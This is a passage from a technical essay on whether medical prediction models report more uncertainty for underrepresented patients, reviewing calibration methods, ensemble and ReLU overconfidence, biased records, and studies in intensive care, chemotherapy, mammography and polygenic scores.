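Another objection is that, although uncertainty should match the evidence, the evidence about a person is not the same as the size of her group. Riley and colleagues' kidney injury calculations support this. When the model included ethnicity, Asian patients had much wider intervals on average than White patients, but widths also varied greatly within each group, from 0.03 to 0.66 among Asian patients and from 0.002 to 0.71 among White patients. At least one White patient had a wider interval than any Asian patient, and some Asian patients had narrower intervals than the average White patient. Giving every Asian patient an interval of the group's average width would overstate the uncertainty for some and understate it for others.

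Kompa and colleagues give the example of a person with situs inversus, a condition in which the internal organs are mirrored. A model that locates organs in scans should be very uncertain about this patient, even if he belongs to the majority by every demographic measure.

Carruthers, Straw and colleagues (2022), in *Representational ethical model calibration*, looked for such patients in UK Biobank. They trained a neural network on 150,000 people to predict a measure of long-term blood sugar. Its errors, adjusted for how much each group varies, were larger for men (0.187) than for women (0.151), and larger for people in more deprived areas. They then used a second network to place people with similar combinations of features close together, and divided the result into fifty groups. The errors varied more between these groups than between men and women, smokers and non-smokers, or more and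 less deprived people. The groups weren't clearly separated, so they may not correspond to real types of patient. The experiment measured the network's errors, not its stated uncertainty. Carruthers and colleagues describe the data as balanced and abundant, so the larger errors for men probably don't come from a shortage of men.

The objection is right that a label alone shouldn't widen anyone's interval, but it doesn't follow that developers can ignore labels. Suppose a woman from a small minority has ten years of complete blood pressure and cholesterol records. Her doctor can't learn from them whether high cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease as much in her group as in the majority. If there is a real possibility that it doesn't, and few members of her group are in the training data, the prediction for her is more uncertain than for an equally well-documented majority patient.

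This suggests a more precise version of the second premise, that the evidence is thinner for patients whose combination of features is rare in the training data or to whom patterns learned from other people may not apply. Both are more likely, though not certain, for a patient from an underrepresented group.

### Could admitting ignorance become an excuse?

A hospital could attach wide intervals to its predictions for Asian patients and tell its doctors to use the model with caution for them. The warning would be honest, but doing nothing more would be unfair, because the model would still be less useful for Asian patients than for the majority. It would be even less fair where uncertainty counts against people, as when a lender turns down applicants it knows little about.

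This hospital would fail the standard that Carruthers and colleagues call epistemic equity, which they define as "equal maximisation of model fidelity across the population". Fidelity means how well the model performs on whatever measure suits its task. Equity requires equal performance if nothing prevents equally good knowledge about everyone. If there is a limit that no one can change, every group must fall equally short of the best performance attainable for it. Their framework "neither assumes nor accepts" that knowledge about some groups must stay worse. They argue that if researchers can identify a group from its features, a model can learn those features too, so its poor performance on the group may be fixable.

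By this standard, even when an interval accurately reflects what the hospital knows today, the hospital still has a duty to know more next year. Reporting a narrow interval wouldn't fulfil that duty either, and it would hide the lack of knowledge behind it. It is harder to decide which limits are really outside anyone's power. If a disease has only 200 known patients in the world, researchers may have to accept wide intervals for now. But if a hospital's records contain few Asian patients because of where it is, other hospitals may have the missing data.

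Measuring uncertainty can also help developers make training data more representative. Bhatt and colleagues suggest testing a model on people who resemble those it will serve. High epistemic uncertainty would suggest that the training data don't represent some of them well. Developers could then find out which groups are missing and change how they collect data.

Collecting data in this way can greatly reduce the number of new patients needed. In the hospital with 1,000 majority patients and 20 minority patients, adding the records of 60 more minority patients would roughly halve the width of the minority's interval in the model that includes group membership. If the hospital instead waited for new patients in the usual proportions, it would need 3,060 of them to get those 60.

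Carruthers and colleagues tried to make their network more equitable by retraining it with extra copies of the records of people for whom it had performed worse than the median. The average scaled error for these people fell by 0.027, but it rose by 0.081 for everyone else and by 0.042 overall. The copies added no new information, so the network gained accuracy for some people at the expense of others. Carruthers and colleagues argue that only methods that add information could plausibly improve both equity and overall accuracy. They think collecting new data, chosen for its likely effect on equity, is in theory the most powerful remedy.

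None of this guarantees that anyone will collect the data. Bhatt and colleagues warn that gathering more diverse data isn't always simple, and that existing samples may be too small even to show whether a model is biased. Riley and colleagues, who designed their sample size formula partly for this purpose, caution that precise predictions don't necessarily lead to equal health. A hospital may still treat wide intervals as an excuse, but hiding the uncertainty would make it harder for patients and regulators to object.

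### Telling patients

Even if developers should calculate the uncertainty, telling patients about it might confuse or distress them. Many people struggle to understand even a single risk. Bhatt and colleagues cite a survey in Germany and the United States in which 20% of participants couldn't say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the largest risk of getting a disease. The International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration, which issues guidance on materials that help patients choose between treatments, advises caution about presenting uncertainty around risks. According to Riley and colleagues, its reasons are that such uncertainty may be "psychologically aversive and difficult to understand" and that nobody has yet established the best way to communicate it.

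Other research is more favourable to openness about uncertainty. *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians’ communication of uncertainty* found eleven publications that advise doctors to acknowledge uncertainty and explain the available evidence. Three advise doctors to decide how much to say based on the patient and the situation. In one experiment covered by the review, explicitly discussing how much survival times can vary gave cancer patients a more realistic understanding of that variation.

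Patients can even welcome uncertainty. In *Cause or Effect?*, an interview study about the fear that cancer will return, nearly all the patients stressed that every person is unique and that statistics can't capture everything about them, which let them believe that the estimates didn't apply to them. One called herself "not the average Joe", and another avoided looking up her prognosis because she wanted to be "the outlier". These patients were mainly thinking about aleatoric uncertainty, but a patient might treat a wide interval the same way and remember only its hopeful end, which could comfort her but lead her to a worse decision.

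Riley and colleagues want models to quantify the uncertainty of their predictions so that developers, reviewers and doctors can examine it, but they don't recommend showing it to every patient by default. They give the example of a man whose estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses may decide that even a 10% risk is low enough to skip a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old may ask for more tests because his risk could be that high. The Ewing sarcoma group member who considered it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of uncertainty also accepted that some families won't want the information, especially when only one treatment is available.

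Leaving the choice to doctors poses a particular risk for underrepresented patients. Wide intervals are harder to explain than narrow ones and more likely to cause worry, so a doctor who wants to spare patients distress has the most reason not to mention the widest. The patients told least about the uncertainty would then often be those with the least evidence behind their predictions. A doctor could avoid this by asking every patient how much they want to know before looking at the interval's width.

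## Why can a model be confident about people it has hardly seen?

Logistic regression has a formula that widens the confidence interval around a patient's prediction when few training patients share her features. Neural networks, which developers often choose for scans and long medical records, usually lack such a formula. Doctors may read the network's output probability as a measure of confidence, or developers may train several networks and check whether they agree. Both practices can lead to false confidence about people who were rare in the training data. Biased records can also cause false confidence in any kind of model.

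### A high probability doesn't mean a familiar patient

Suppose a model uses one blood test to predict whether an intensive-care patient will die. The test's values ranged from 1 to 3 in the training data, and the model learned that the log-odds of death are 2 × (value − 2). The predicted risk is 50% at a value of 2, which is the decision boundary, and 88% at 3. For a new patient with a value of 6, twice the highest value in the training data, the predicted risk is 99.97%. The model is more confident about her than about any patient it was trained on, because its confidence depends on how far her value is from the boundary, regardless of whether it has seen similar patients.

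Networks that choose between several answers usually end with softmax, a function that turns a score for each answer into probabilities that add up to 100%. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a cactus. It has to divide 100% between the two animals, and might return 15% and 85%. The same thing can happen when a network trained to distinguish two diseases receives the scan of a patient with a third.

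*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, in a very common type of network, confidence can get arbitrarily close to 100% as patients become less like those in the training data. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged (when they are called active) and replace a negative one with zero. Everything else in the network is multiplication and addition with fixed numbers, so as long as the same units are active, the score for each answer is a linear function of the patient's features. The network therefore divides the space of possible patients into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formulas.

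Multiplying all of a patient's features by a larger and larger number eventually moves the input into a region it never leaves, where each answer's score changes at a constant rate. Unless two answers have exactly the same formula apart from a constant, which hardly ever happens, one score moves further ahead of the others, and softmax turns the growing gap into a probability that approaches 100%.

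After temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the scores by a constant, the probability can still get as high, but only for a patient further from the training data. A model that abstains only when this probability is low will still make a prediction for her. Hein and colleagues contrast such models with radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to training examples. Far from the data, these networks give every answer about the same probability.

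Real patients are more likely to be extreme in one feature than in all of them. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extends the theorem to this case. Its example is a person whose brain scans and dementia scores date from 2005 to 2008 and who has a new scan in 2025. Only the new scan's date is far from the earlier records, but a standard network may still put nearly all the probability on one stage of the disease.

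In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested uncertainty methods on models that predict death in intensive care. They multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 and checked whether the altered records received more uncertainty than the originals. Most methods assigned the altered records less uncertainty, and the problem got worse as the factor increased. A data-entry error could therefore make such a model more confident.

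Later work has partly solved this. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the single best value of each weight in the network's last layer with a bell curve of plausible values. For yes-or-no predictions, log-odds of z then shrink to approximately

z / √(1 + πv/8)

where v is the variance of the log-odds. Far from the data, z and √v both grow in proportion to the distance, so the result levels off. In the blood test example, suppose the boundary is known exactly and the slope of 2 has a standard error of 1. However high the test value, the predicted risk then stays below about 96%.

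That limit can still be much too high. With four times as many patients, the standard error would fall to about 0.5 and the limit would rise to 99.8%, even if all the new patients had values between 1 and 3. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra answer that gets most of the probability for inputs far from the training data. But Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that, under mild conditions, several popular uncertainty methods, including ensembles of ReLU networks, still level off at a fixed uncertainty as a feature becomes more extreme.

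The theorems apply to extreme values, so they have limited relevance to underrepresented groups. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that pixels have a maximum brightness, and a woman from a small ethnic minority may have ordinary values for every feature. Output probabilities can also help somewhat in spotting unfamiliar inputs. Fakour and colleagues cite research in which these probabilities did "reasonably well" for deep networks with high-dimensional data and little aleatoric uncertainty.

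### Different patients can look identical inside the network

A more direct check is to measure how much a new patient differs from the training patients. Developers often do this with the network's internal features, the small set of numbers it calculates from a scan or record before making a prediction. This works only if those numbers preserve the difference between familiar and unfamiliar patients.

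Suppose a network combines the results of two blood tests, A and B, into a single internal feature, A − B. A typical training patient has values of 5 and 3, and a very unusual new patient has 50 and 48. The feature equals 2 for both patients. Every later step uses only this feature, so the unusual patient gets the same prediction and the same uncertainty as the typical one.

Researchers call this feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes it in networks that end with a Gaussian process, a method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The Gaussian process should be cautious about unfamiliar inputs, but it is very confident about them if the network has placed them on top of familiar ones. The usual training objective directly encourages this. (Constraints on the network can keep the two apart,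 as *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) shows.)

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why training discards the information. If every training image is a slide of colon tissue, the features that identify an image as a colon slide don't help a network tell tissue types apart. Yang and colleagues prove that a network that keeps only what its task requires loses those features completely. By the same reasoning, a network trained only on photographs of light skin would gain little from representing skin colour, and might then treat a photograph of dark skin as familiar. However, real networks don't compress their inputs that thoroughly, and Yang and colleagues tested different kinds of images rather than different groups of people.

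In one test, a network trained on colon slides also received handwritten digits, everyday photographs, chest X-rays and other foreign images. A threshold on the network's highest output probability that caught 95% of the foreign images would also have rejected, on average, 53% of the ordinary colon slides. That share was only 3% when the foreign images were chest X-rays, but 96% when they were photographs of textures.

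### Models can agree on the same error

A deep ensemble is several copies of a network trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If the copies disagree about a patient, developers take this as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Dropout produces a similar measure from one network by repeating the prediction with different random units switched off.

The networks in an ensemble can agree closely about a patient and all be wrong, because they learned from the same records. Suppose five networks estimate Beth's risk of heart disease at 19%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 21%, which makes 20% look very reliable. If their training records include few women like Beth, all five may have applied the same pattern from other women to her. If that pattern doesn't hold for her, her true risk could be 40%. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of engineering models,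 points out that neither ensembles nor dropout compares a new case with the training data. These methods show that Beth is unusual only if the estimates for her happen to differ.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that ensembles miss part of the uncertainty even without such a shared error. A model's predictions depend on random choices during training, such as the starting weights, and on which patients happened to be sampled. The members of a deep ensemble are all trained on the same sample, so their disagreement reflects only the random choices. In a simulation where Jiménez and colleagues could draw as many new datasets as they liked, the variation from both sources together was larger than the ensemble's estimate.

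The bootstrap does vary the sample, but in their experiments its estimates were also too low. It is also limited in Beth's case, because if no training patient carries her gene variant, none of the thousand resampled datasets will include a carrier either.

In an extreme example from Young, eight small networks predicted the outcome for a type of case whose true risk was either 10% or 90%, and nothing in the data showed which. The best possible prediction was 50%, and all eight networks converged on it with more training. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true epistemic uncertainty, measured on the same scale, stayed at 0.368.

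The prediction of 50% accurately reflects the uncertainty. A few records from patients of this type would show which risk was right, but a doctor who saw that the networks agreed might think the outcome was purely a matter of chance.

Disagreement within an ensemble can also be too large. Young proves that when a linear model can fit the data in many different ways, the spread of the ensemble's predictions depends on how widely the developers vary the starting weights. So the spread, whether small or large, does not directly measure how little information the data contain about a patient.

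How often an ensemble's members agree too much depends on the type of network. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks for data whose cases are linked, such as traffic sensors on connected roads. The members had different weights but made nearly identical predictions, even after the data had shifted and their errors had grown.

### Shortcuts fail where the pattern reverses

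A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in most of the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose 98% of a network's training images come from a large hospital and 2% from a small clinic. The hospital uses its portable X-ray machine for very ill patients, and 95% of the people in those images have pneumonia. The clinic uses a portable machine for routine checks, and 5% of its patients have pneumonia. The network can recognise when an image was taken with a portable machine.

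If each site supplies the same share of the portable images as it does of all images, 93.2% of the portable images show pneumonia. A network that relies on the machine will predict a risk of about 93% for a clinic patient whose risk is 5%. With 10,000 portable images, the 95% interval runs from 92.7% to 93.7%. Overall calibration is perfect, and the 200 images from the clinic have lowered the prediction by less than two percentage points.

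Disagreement within an ensemble sometimes reveals that its networks have learned a shortcut, even when each network is confident. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits from 1 to 9 into three classes, after colouring training images according to class. They then showed the networks uncoloured images of a 0. If at least 95% of the training images had been coloured, the networks usually chose different classes, each with almost full confidence.

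Disagreement between the networks didn't always reveal the shortcut. When the shortcut was a single coloured pixel in every training image, the networks disagreed at first but began to agree again as training continued. Wimmer and colleagues also note that all the members of an ensemble may learn the same shortcut. The colour was missing from their test images, but the clinic's images do contain the signs of a portable machine, so every network that relied on those signs would make the same mistake with high confidence.

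### More data can't correct a biased record

In the examples so far, the training data recorded the facts correctly. But training data often contain errors, and these may be larger for some groups than for others.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted future health costs as a stand-in for illness, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an uncertainty interval for the costs would not have revealed this bias.

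Underdiagnosis causes a similar problem when records count undiagnosed patients as healthy. Suppose 20% of a group have a disease, but doctors diagnose only half of them. The records then show a rate of 10%.

| Records from the group | Recorded cases | 95% interval | Does it include the true rate of 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3% to 30% | Yes |
| 2,000 | 200 | 9% to 11% | No |

With 20 records, the interval includes the true rate only because scarce data make it wide. It narrows as records are added, and by 2,000 it excludes the true rate. A hospital that tried to fix the group's underrepresentation by collecting more of the same records would create false confidence. A calibration check wouldn't reveal the error, because it would compare the model's predictions with the same incomplete diagnoses.

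Measuring devices can also be biased. A pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, tends to read too high on darker skin. A model that receives a reading of 94% cannot tell from that number whether the true level is 94% or 90%.

This bias is easier to correct than underdiagnosis if the outcomes are reliable. Suppose the hospital correctly records who later needs a ventilator. With enough patients, a model that includes skin colour could learn that a reading of 94% means a higher risk for people with darker skin. A model without skin colour would average the risk over everyone with the same reading. But if doctors also use the oximeter to decide who counts as seriously ill, the same error affects both the reading and the recorded outcome, and the model can't learn to correct it.

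### Large pretrained models solve part of the problem

Many developers now start from a large model already trained on a wide variety of data. Yang and colleagues tested whether this helps, using DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. They left it unchanged and measured how close its internal features for each new image were to those for the colon slides. When set to catch 95% of the foreign images, this method rejected 0.0% of the ordinary slides, compared with 53% for the network trained on slides. That network had also started from a pretrained model, but further training on colon slides alone had apparently removed much of the useful information.

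The unchanged model did much worse at detecting types of colon tissue that Yang and colleagues had left out of the training data. Catching 95% of those slides would have meant rejecting 67% of the familiar ones. Averaged over ten datasets, the share of familiar images rejected at that detection rate was 0.9% for foreign images and 79.7% for missing classes. A slide from an underrepresented patient is the same kind of image as the other slides, so detecting that the patient is unusual is probably closer to detecting a missing class than a foreign image.

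Pretraining can also make disagreement between networks less informative. Young's proof that ensembles converge applies to networks pretrained on many datasets so that they can make predictions from a new dataset without further training. If their training works as intended, these networks agree more and more closely, no matter how much is still unknown about the patient.

Large language models often overstate their confidence when they put it into words. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced the inflated confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the models' middle and later layers. Within each model, at least 80% of this set was the same across different collections of questions, which suggests that some of the overconfidence comes from a general mechanism that depends little on the particular question. The experiments didn't compare patient groups, but they give a reason not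 to treat a language model's "90% sure" as evidence that it has learned from many similar patients.

### What uncertainty estimates can detect

Epistemic uncertainty estimates can be higher for groups with little data, as the wider intervals for Asian patients in the kidney injury example showed. But many methods don't give higher uncertainty even for patients from groups absent from the training data. Ulmer and colleagues removed groups from intensive-care data, including groups defined by ethnicity, sex and diagnosis, and tested whether the models were more uncertain about them. The models were clearly more uncertain only about newborns, who also differed from the other patients on the largest share of features.

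A model's misplaced confidence sometimes comes from the limits of the recorded data rather than a fault in the method. If a Black patient's test results look like those of many White patients, no comparison of recorded features can identify her as unfamiliar, even if the same results mean something different for her.

Uncertainty estimates are much worse at detecting systematic error, which pushes the predictions for a group in the same direction every time. Jiménez and colleagues show that such an error can end up in the wrong category. Some networks predict both an average and the amount of noise around it, and the noise they learn includes the square of any systematic error in the average. Suppose people's lung capacities vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 0.3 litres, but a model's average for a small group is 0.4 litres too high. If the model learns the noise for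 that group separately, it will report

√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 litres

The total uncertainty is about right, but the model classifies all of it as aleatoric, which wrongly implies that none of it can be reduced. If the model instead learns one noise level for everyone, and the group makes up 2% of the data, it will report about 0.305 litres, which barely reflects the error for the group. If the device itself reads 0.4 litres too high for the group, the predictions match the recorded values, so comparing them reveals no error.

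Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and looking for systematic error separately, using expert knowledge or data held back from training. Held-back records help only if they don't contain the same error. For example, researchers need oxygen levels measured directly in blood samples to check a pulse oximeter, and they need to test people who have never had a diagnosis to find out how many cases doctors have missed.

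## Do medical models in fact report more uncertainty for underrepresented patients?

Some models do, but the size of the group is often not the main reason. A model's uncertainty about a patient also depends on how high her risk is, how complete her records are and how the developers measure uncertainty. Researchers who find more uncertainty about a small group still have to show that its size is the cause.

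As in the foot ulcer study, the same spread in log-odds covers more percentage points the closer a risk is to 50%. If the log-odds have a standard error of s, the standard error of the risk p is about p(1 − p) × s. A group with more illness can therefore have more uncertain predictions than a healthier group, even if the model has equally good evidence about both.

### Intensive care: uncertainty follows the death rate

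Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, trained 200 copies of a neural network, differing only in their random seed, to predict whether a patient in intensive care would die in hospital. The data came from 46,520 patients at a Boston hospital. The copies performed almost equally well overall. Given one patient who died and one who survived, each copy assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time. But for some patients, the copies' predictions differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points.

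The researchers then compared average uncertainty between groups of hospital stays. They divided the stays by sex, with 3,089 by men and 2,548 by women, and by age, with 773 by newborns and four groups of 1,216 adult stays each. Uncertainty and the death rate both rose with each older age group. Newborns were the smallest group but had the lowest uncertainty, while the oldest adults had the highest, although their group was as large as the other adult groups. Predictions were slightly more uncertain for women than for men, but women also died slightly more often, so this comparison can't separate the effect of their smaller number from that of their higher risk.

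Among copies of the model trained with different random seeds, those that performed better for men tended to perform worse for women (correlation −0.44). A hospital that picked a copy based on overall performance would therefore tend to favor one sex without knowing it.

Dusenberry and colleagues found that their network was more uncertain about rarer words in doctors' notes. A Bayesian version of the network learned a range of plausible numerical representations for each word instead of just one. The range was very narrow for "the", which appeared 41,803 times in the training data, and among the ten widest for "colonial", which appeared 198 times. The link was loose, since "tracing" had the fifth most certain representation despite being about a quarter rarer than the other nine words in the top ten. A network's uncertainty can therefore reflect how rare a feature was in its training data,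 but this helps a patient from a small group only if her record contains rare features, and often it won't.

The study has two main weaknesses for this question. It compared sexes and ages but not races, and its ensemble varied only the random seed, not the sample of patients.

### Chemotherapy: more uncertainty about Black patients

Race appears in *A Bayesian approach to predictive uncertainty in chemotherapy patients*, by Fanconi, de Hond and colleagues (2023). They used 760 variables from the records of 8,439 cancer patients at Stanford to predict who would need emergency care or a hospital admission within 30 days of starting chemotherapy. Their best model was a Bayesian logistic regression, which gives each patient a distribution of plausible risks. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of that distribution.

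The median uncertainty was 6.5 percentage points for Black patients and 3.9 for White patients. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that the small number of Black patients may be the reason. But Black patients also needed emergency care or admission more often, which by itself raises uncertainty. The last column below estimates this effect by scaling the figure for White patients by p(1 − p), using each group's overall rate as its typical risk.

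| Race | Patients | Needed emergency care or admission | Reported uncertainty (points) | Expected from the level of risk alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4,630 | 14% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Asian | 1,897 | 16% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Black | 233 | 22% | 6.5 | 5.5 |

On this rough estimate, higher risk accounts for about 1.6 points of the 2.6-point gap between Black and White patients. The remaining point is consistent with the model having less evidence about Black patients, but that figure is shaky because the researchers measured uncertainty on only a fifth of the patients, which would include about 47 Black people.

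Comparisons by cancer type and stage support the idea that uncertainty rises with a group's risk. Predictions for the 569 patients with prostate cancer had the lowest uncertainty of any cancer type, 1.1 points, although several other types had far more patients. Only 2% of the patients with prostate cancer needed emergency care or admission. Stage IV was the largest stage group and had the highest uncertainty, and 21% of its patients needed emergency care or admission.

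Fanconi and colleagues treat the racial difference as algorithmic bias and believe that uncertainty shouldn't differ by race. That seems wrong if the model has really learned less about Black patients, because equal uncertainty would then overstate how confident it should be about them. It would be better to ask whether 6.5 points is the right difference, but we can't tell from their results because, as they acknowledge, there is no ground truth for uncertainty.

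The uncertainty may also be too small for some patients. The researchers replaced missing vital signs with the average value and missing laboratory results with the average of the ten most similar patients. The model treats these guesses as measurements, so having many blank fields doesn't widen a patient's distribution.

### Mammograms: the answer depends on the measure

Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, used 108,190 mammograms from 33 sites. They trained a network to sort breasts into the four density categories that radiologists use. They then repeated each prediction 100 times with dropout and calculated four measures of uncertainty from the results.

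The table shows two of those measures for some of the groups. One is the gap between 100% and the highest average probability that the network gave to any category. The other is the variance of the probabilities over the 100 repetitions. Agreement with radiologists is on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Group | Share of the data | Agreement with radiologists | Gap below 100% | Variance (thousandths) |
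|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 80.7% | 0.647 | 0.287 | 3.5 |
| Hispanic patients | 3.7% | 0.573 | 0.285 | 4.3 |
| Asian patients | 1.8% | 0.627 | 0.296 | 3.5 |
| Most common scanner | 55.8% | 0.658 | 0.280 | 3.4 |
| Rarest scanner types | 2.5% | 0.551 | 0.270 | 5.9 |

Lu and colleagues found no significant relationship between race and uncertainty. Asian patients made up a tiny share of the data but had the same variance as White patients. Hispanic patients had the highest variance of any racial group, and the network's predictions matched radiologists' readings least well for them. Hispanic patients also had the lowest uncertainty by the study's other measure, though the difference from White patients was well within the variation between training runs.

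The contrast is sharper for scanners. The network performed worst on images from the rarest scanner types. Variance correctly ranked these images as the most uncertain, but output probability ranked them as the most certain.

The choice of uncertainty measure also matters if a clinic sets aside the most uncertain cases. Excluding the most uncertain 25% raised overall agreement from 0.646 to 0.682. As the share excluded rose from 1% to 25%, the performance gap between scanner types grew from 0.064 to 0.082 when the researchers chose cases by output probability, but shrank from 0.061 to 0.040 when they used variance. The gap between racial groups grew with all four measures, but least with variance.

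Lu and colleagues did find that the network was less certain about the two rarer density categories than the two common ones. Feature collapse could explain this contrast with race, because the network's task required it to represent density but not race. The experiment tested only dropout, and only for predicting density, not cancer. Its test data would include roughly 140 Asian patients.

### Income and reoffending: groups that aren't what they seem

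Research outside medicine appears to show the effect of group size more directly. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained networks on American census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000. They divided people into four groups by sex and income, and women earning at least that much were the smallest group. Between the 100th and 300th passes through the training data, the network changed its prediction at least once for almost twice as large a share of these women as of any other group. Dropout and a Bayesian network also gave these women the highest uncertainty.

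Ganesh and colleagues conclude that predictions for underrepresented groups are more uncertain. But they defined the group partly by the outcome the network was predicting. Among women with similar jobs and education, those who earn more than $50,000 are the exceptions, so predictions for them will naturally be less certain. The result therefore doesn't show that predictions were less certain for women than for men. Dusenberry and colleagues saw the same pattern in intensive care, where predictions varied more on average for patients who died than for those who survived. Doctors can't use such a finding because they don't know in advance which patients will die.

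Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, show that a model's uncertainty can differ between groups even when group sizes and accuracy don't. They generated two artificial groups of equal size, one much more spread out than the other. A Bayesian network was 95% accurate for both, but its epistemic uncertainty was 2.75 times higher for the spread-out group.

The real data included COMPAS, a set of criminal records often used to study predictions of reoffending. In this dataset, the larger groups had higher epistemic uncertainty.

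| Comparison | Records | Ratio of epistemic uncertainty | Ratio of aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black to White | 3,175 and 2,103 | 1.55 | 1.46 |
| Female to male | 1,175 and 4,997 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Under 25 to over 45 | 1,347 and 1,293 | 4.35 | 3.36 |

The two age groups were almost the same size, but the network was over four times as uncertain about the younger one. In every comparison, the group with more epistemic uncertainty also had more aleatoric uncertainty. This suggests that predictions closer to 50% explain part of the difference, as with the chemotherapy patients. Kuzucu and colleagues offer another explanation, that biased or noisy crime records make some groups harder to predict, but they did not test it against clean records.

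Kuzucu and colleagues also define a model as fair if its uncertainty is the same for every group. By that definition, a model that was rightly more uncertain about a small group would be unfair. They cite Mehta, Shui and Arbel, who found that reducing bias can harm a model's uncertainty estimates.

### Genetic scores: a large loss of accuracy, a slightly wider interval

A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, such as height, or the risk of a disease. Researchers have estimated most of these effects in people of European ancestry. The estimates carry over poorly to other populations, partly because many variants in a score have no effect of their own but tend to be inherited with variants that do. How reliably this happens differs between populations.

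*Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* (Ding, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy falls gradually as a person's genetic distance from the training population increases, so scores can differ in accuracy between two people with the same ancestry label. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* tested scores based on European data for five traits in an American biobank. On average, the scores explained 36.0% as much of the variation in people of American ancestries as in people of European ancestry, 22.5% as much in people of East Asian ancestry and 3.8% as much in people of African ancestry.

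One might expect an honest interval to be far wider for a person of African ancestry, but it needn't be. The most accurate of these scores explained 11% of a trait's variation in people of European ancestry. If it keeps 3.8% of that accuracy, it explains about 0.4% in people of African ancestry. For a trait that varies equally in both groups, an interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variation left unexplained:

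√(1 − 0.004) / √(1 − 0.11) = 1.06

The correct interval is only 6% wider for a person for whom the score has almost no predictive value. It was already very wide for everyone, because the score left 89% of the variation unexplained even in the European group. A doctor judging whether the score is useful for a particular patient would learn more from the share of variation it explains in similar people than from the width of the interval.

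In *Calibrated prediction intervals for polygenic scores across diverse contexts*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed CalPred, a method that adjusts the width of each interval for a person's ancestry, age, sex, income and other circumstances together. They applied it to 72 traits in UK Biobank and All of Us, a large and more diverse American study. Social circumstances affected accuracy about as much as genetic ancestry did. Averaged over the traits, accuracy in All of Us varied by up to about 50% with years of education. Earlier methods gave miscalibrated intervals, and some widths had to change by as much as 80% to contain the true value 90% of the time.

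Lost accuracy alone can hardly explain an adjustment that large. Even if a score explained 40% of a trait's variation in one group and none in another, the second group's intervals would need to be only 29% wider. The largest adjustments probably arise because some traits vary more in some groups, such as older people, than in others. So CalPred's intervals widen where predictions are worse, but the people with the widest ones don't necessarily belong to the smallest group.

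Researchers still disagree about how well CalPred works. Xu and colleagues, who developed the rival method PredInterval, reported problems with CalPred's intervals. In 2026, CalPred's developers replied in *CalPred yields calibrated intervals for polygenic risk prediction* that their intervals reach the intended coverage and stay calibrated across ancestry, age, sex and socioeconomic factors. They say that PredInterval, which targets average coverage across everyone, is miscalibrated when accuracy varies between people. Both sides have a method to defend, so a comparison by an outside group would be more convincing. Any such method also needs people from each context whose traits are already known, and small groups include few such people.

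### Rural patients in a simulation

The results on health records and mammograms come from models that are now several years old. A more recent result appears to clearly support using uncertainty as a warning sign. In *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI*, Anthonio, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) report that a Bayesian network was 15.3% more uncertain about patients at rural and primary care facilities than about patients at large specialist hospitals. It was highly uncertain about 35.7% of the rural patients and 13.1% of those at specialist hospitals. They argue that uncertainty can therefore identify populations that a model serves badly.

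However, all 1,000 patients were simulated, and the researchers set the chance of a missing scan at 45% for rural patients and 10% for specialist hospital patients. The network combines health records, scans and written notes, giving more weight to more precise sources. It treats a missing scan as a source with almost no precision, which necessarily raises its uncertainty. In the tests, its uncertainty was 42.2% higher for patients without scans than for patients with complete data.

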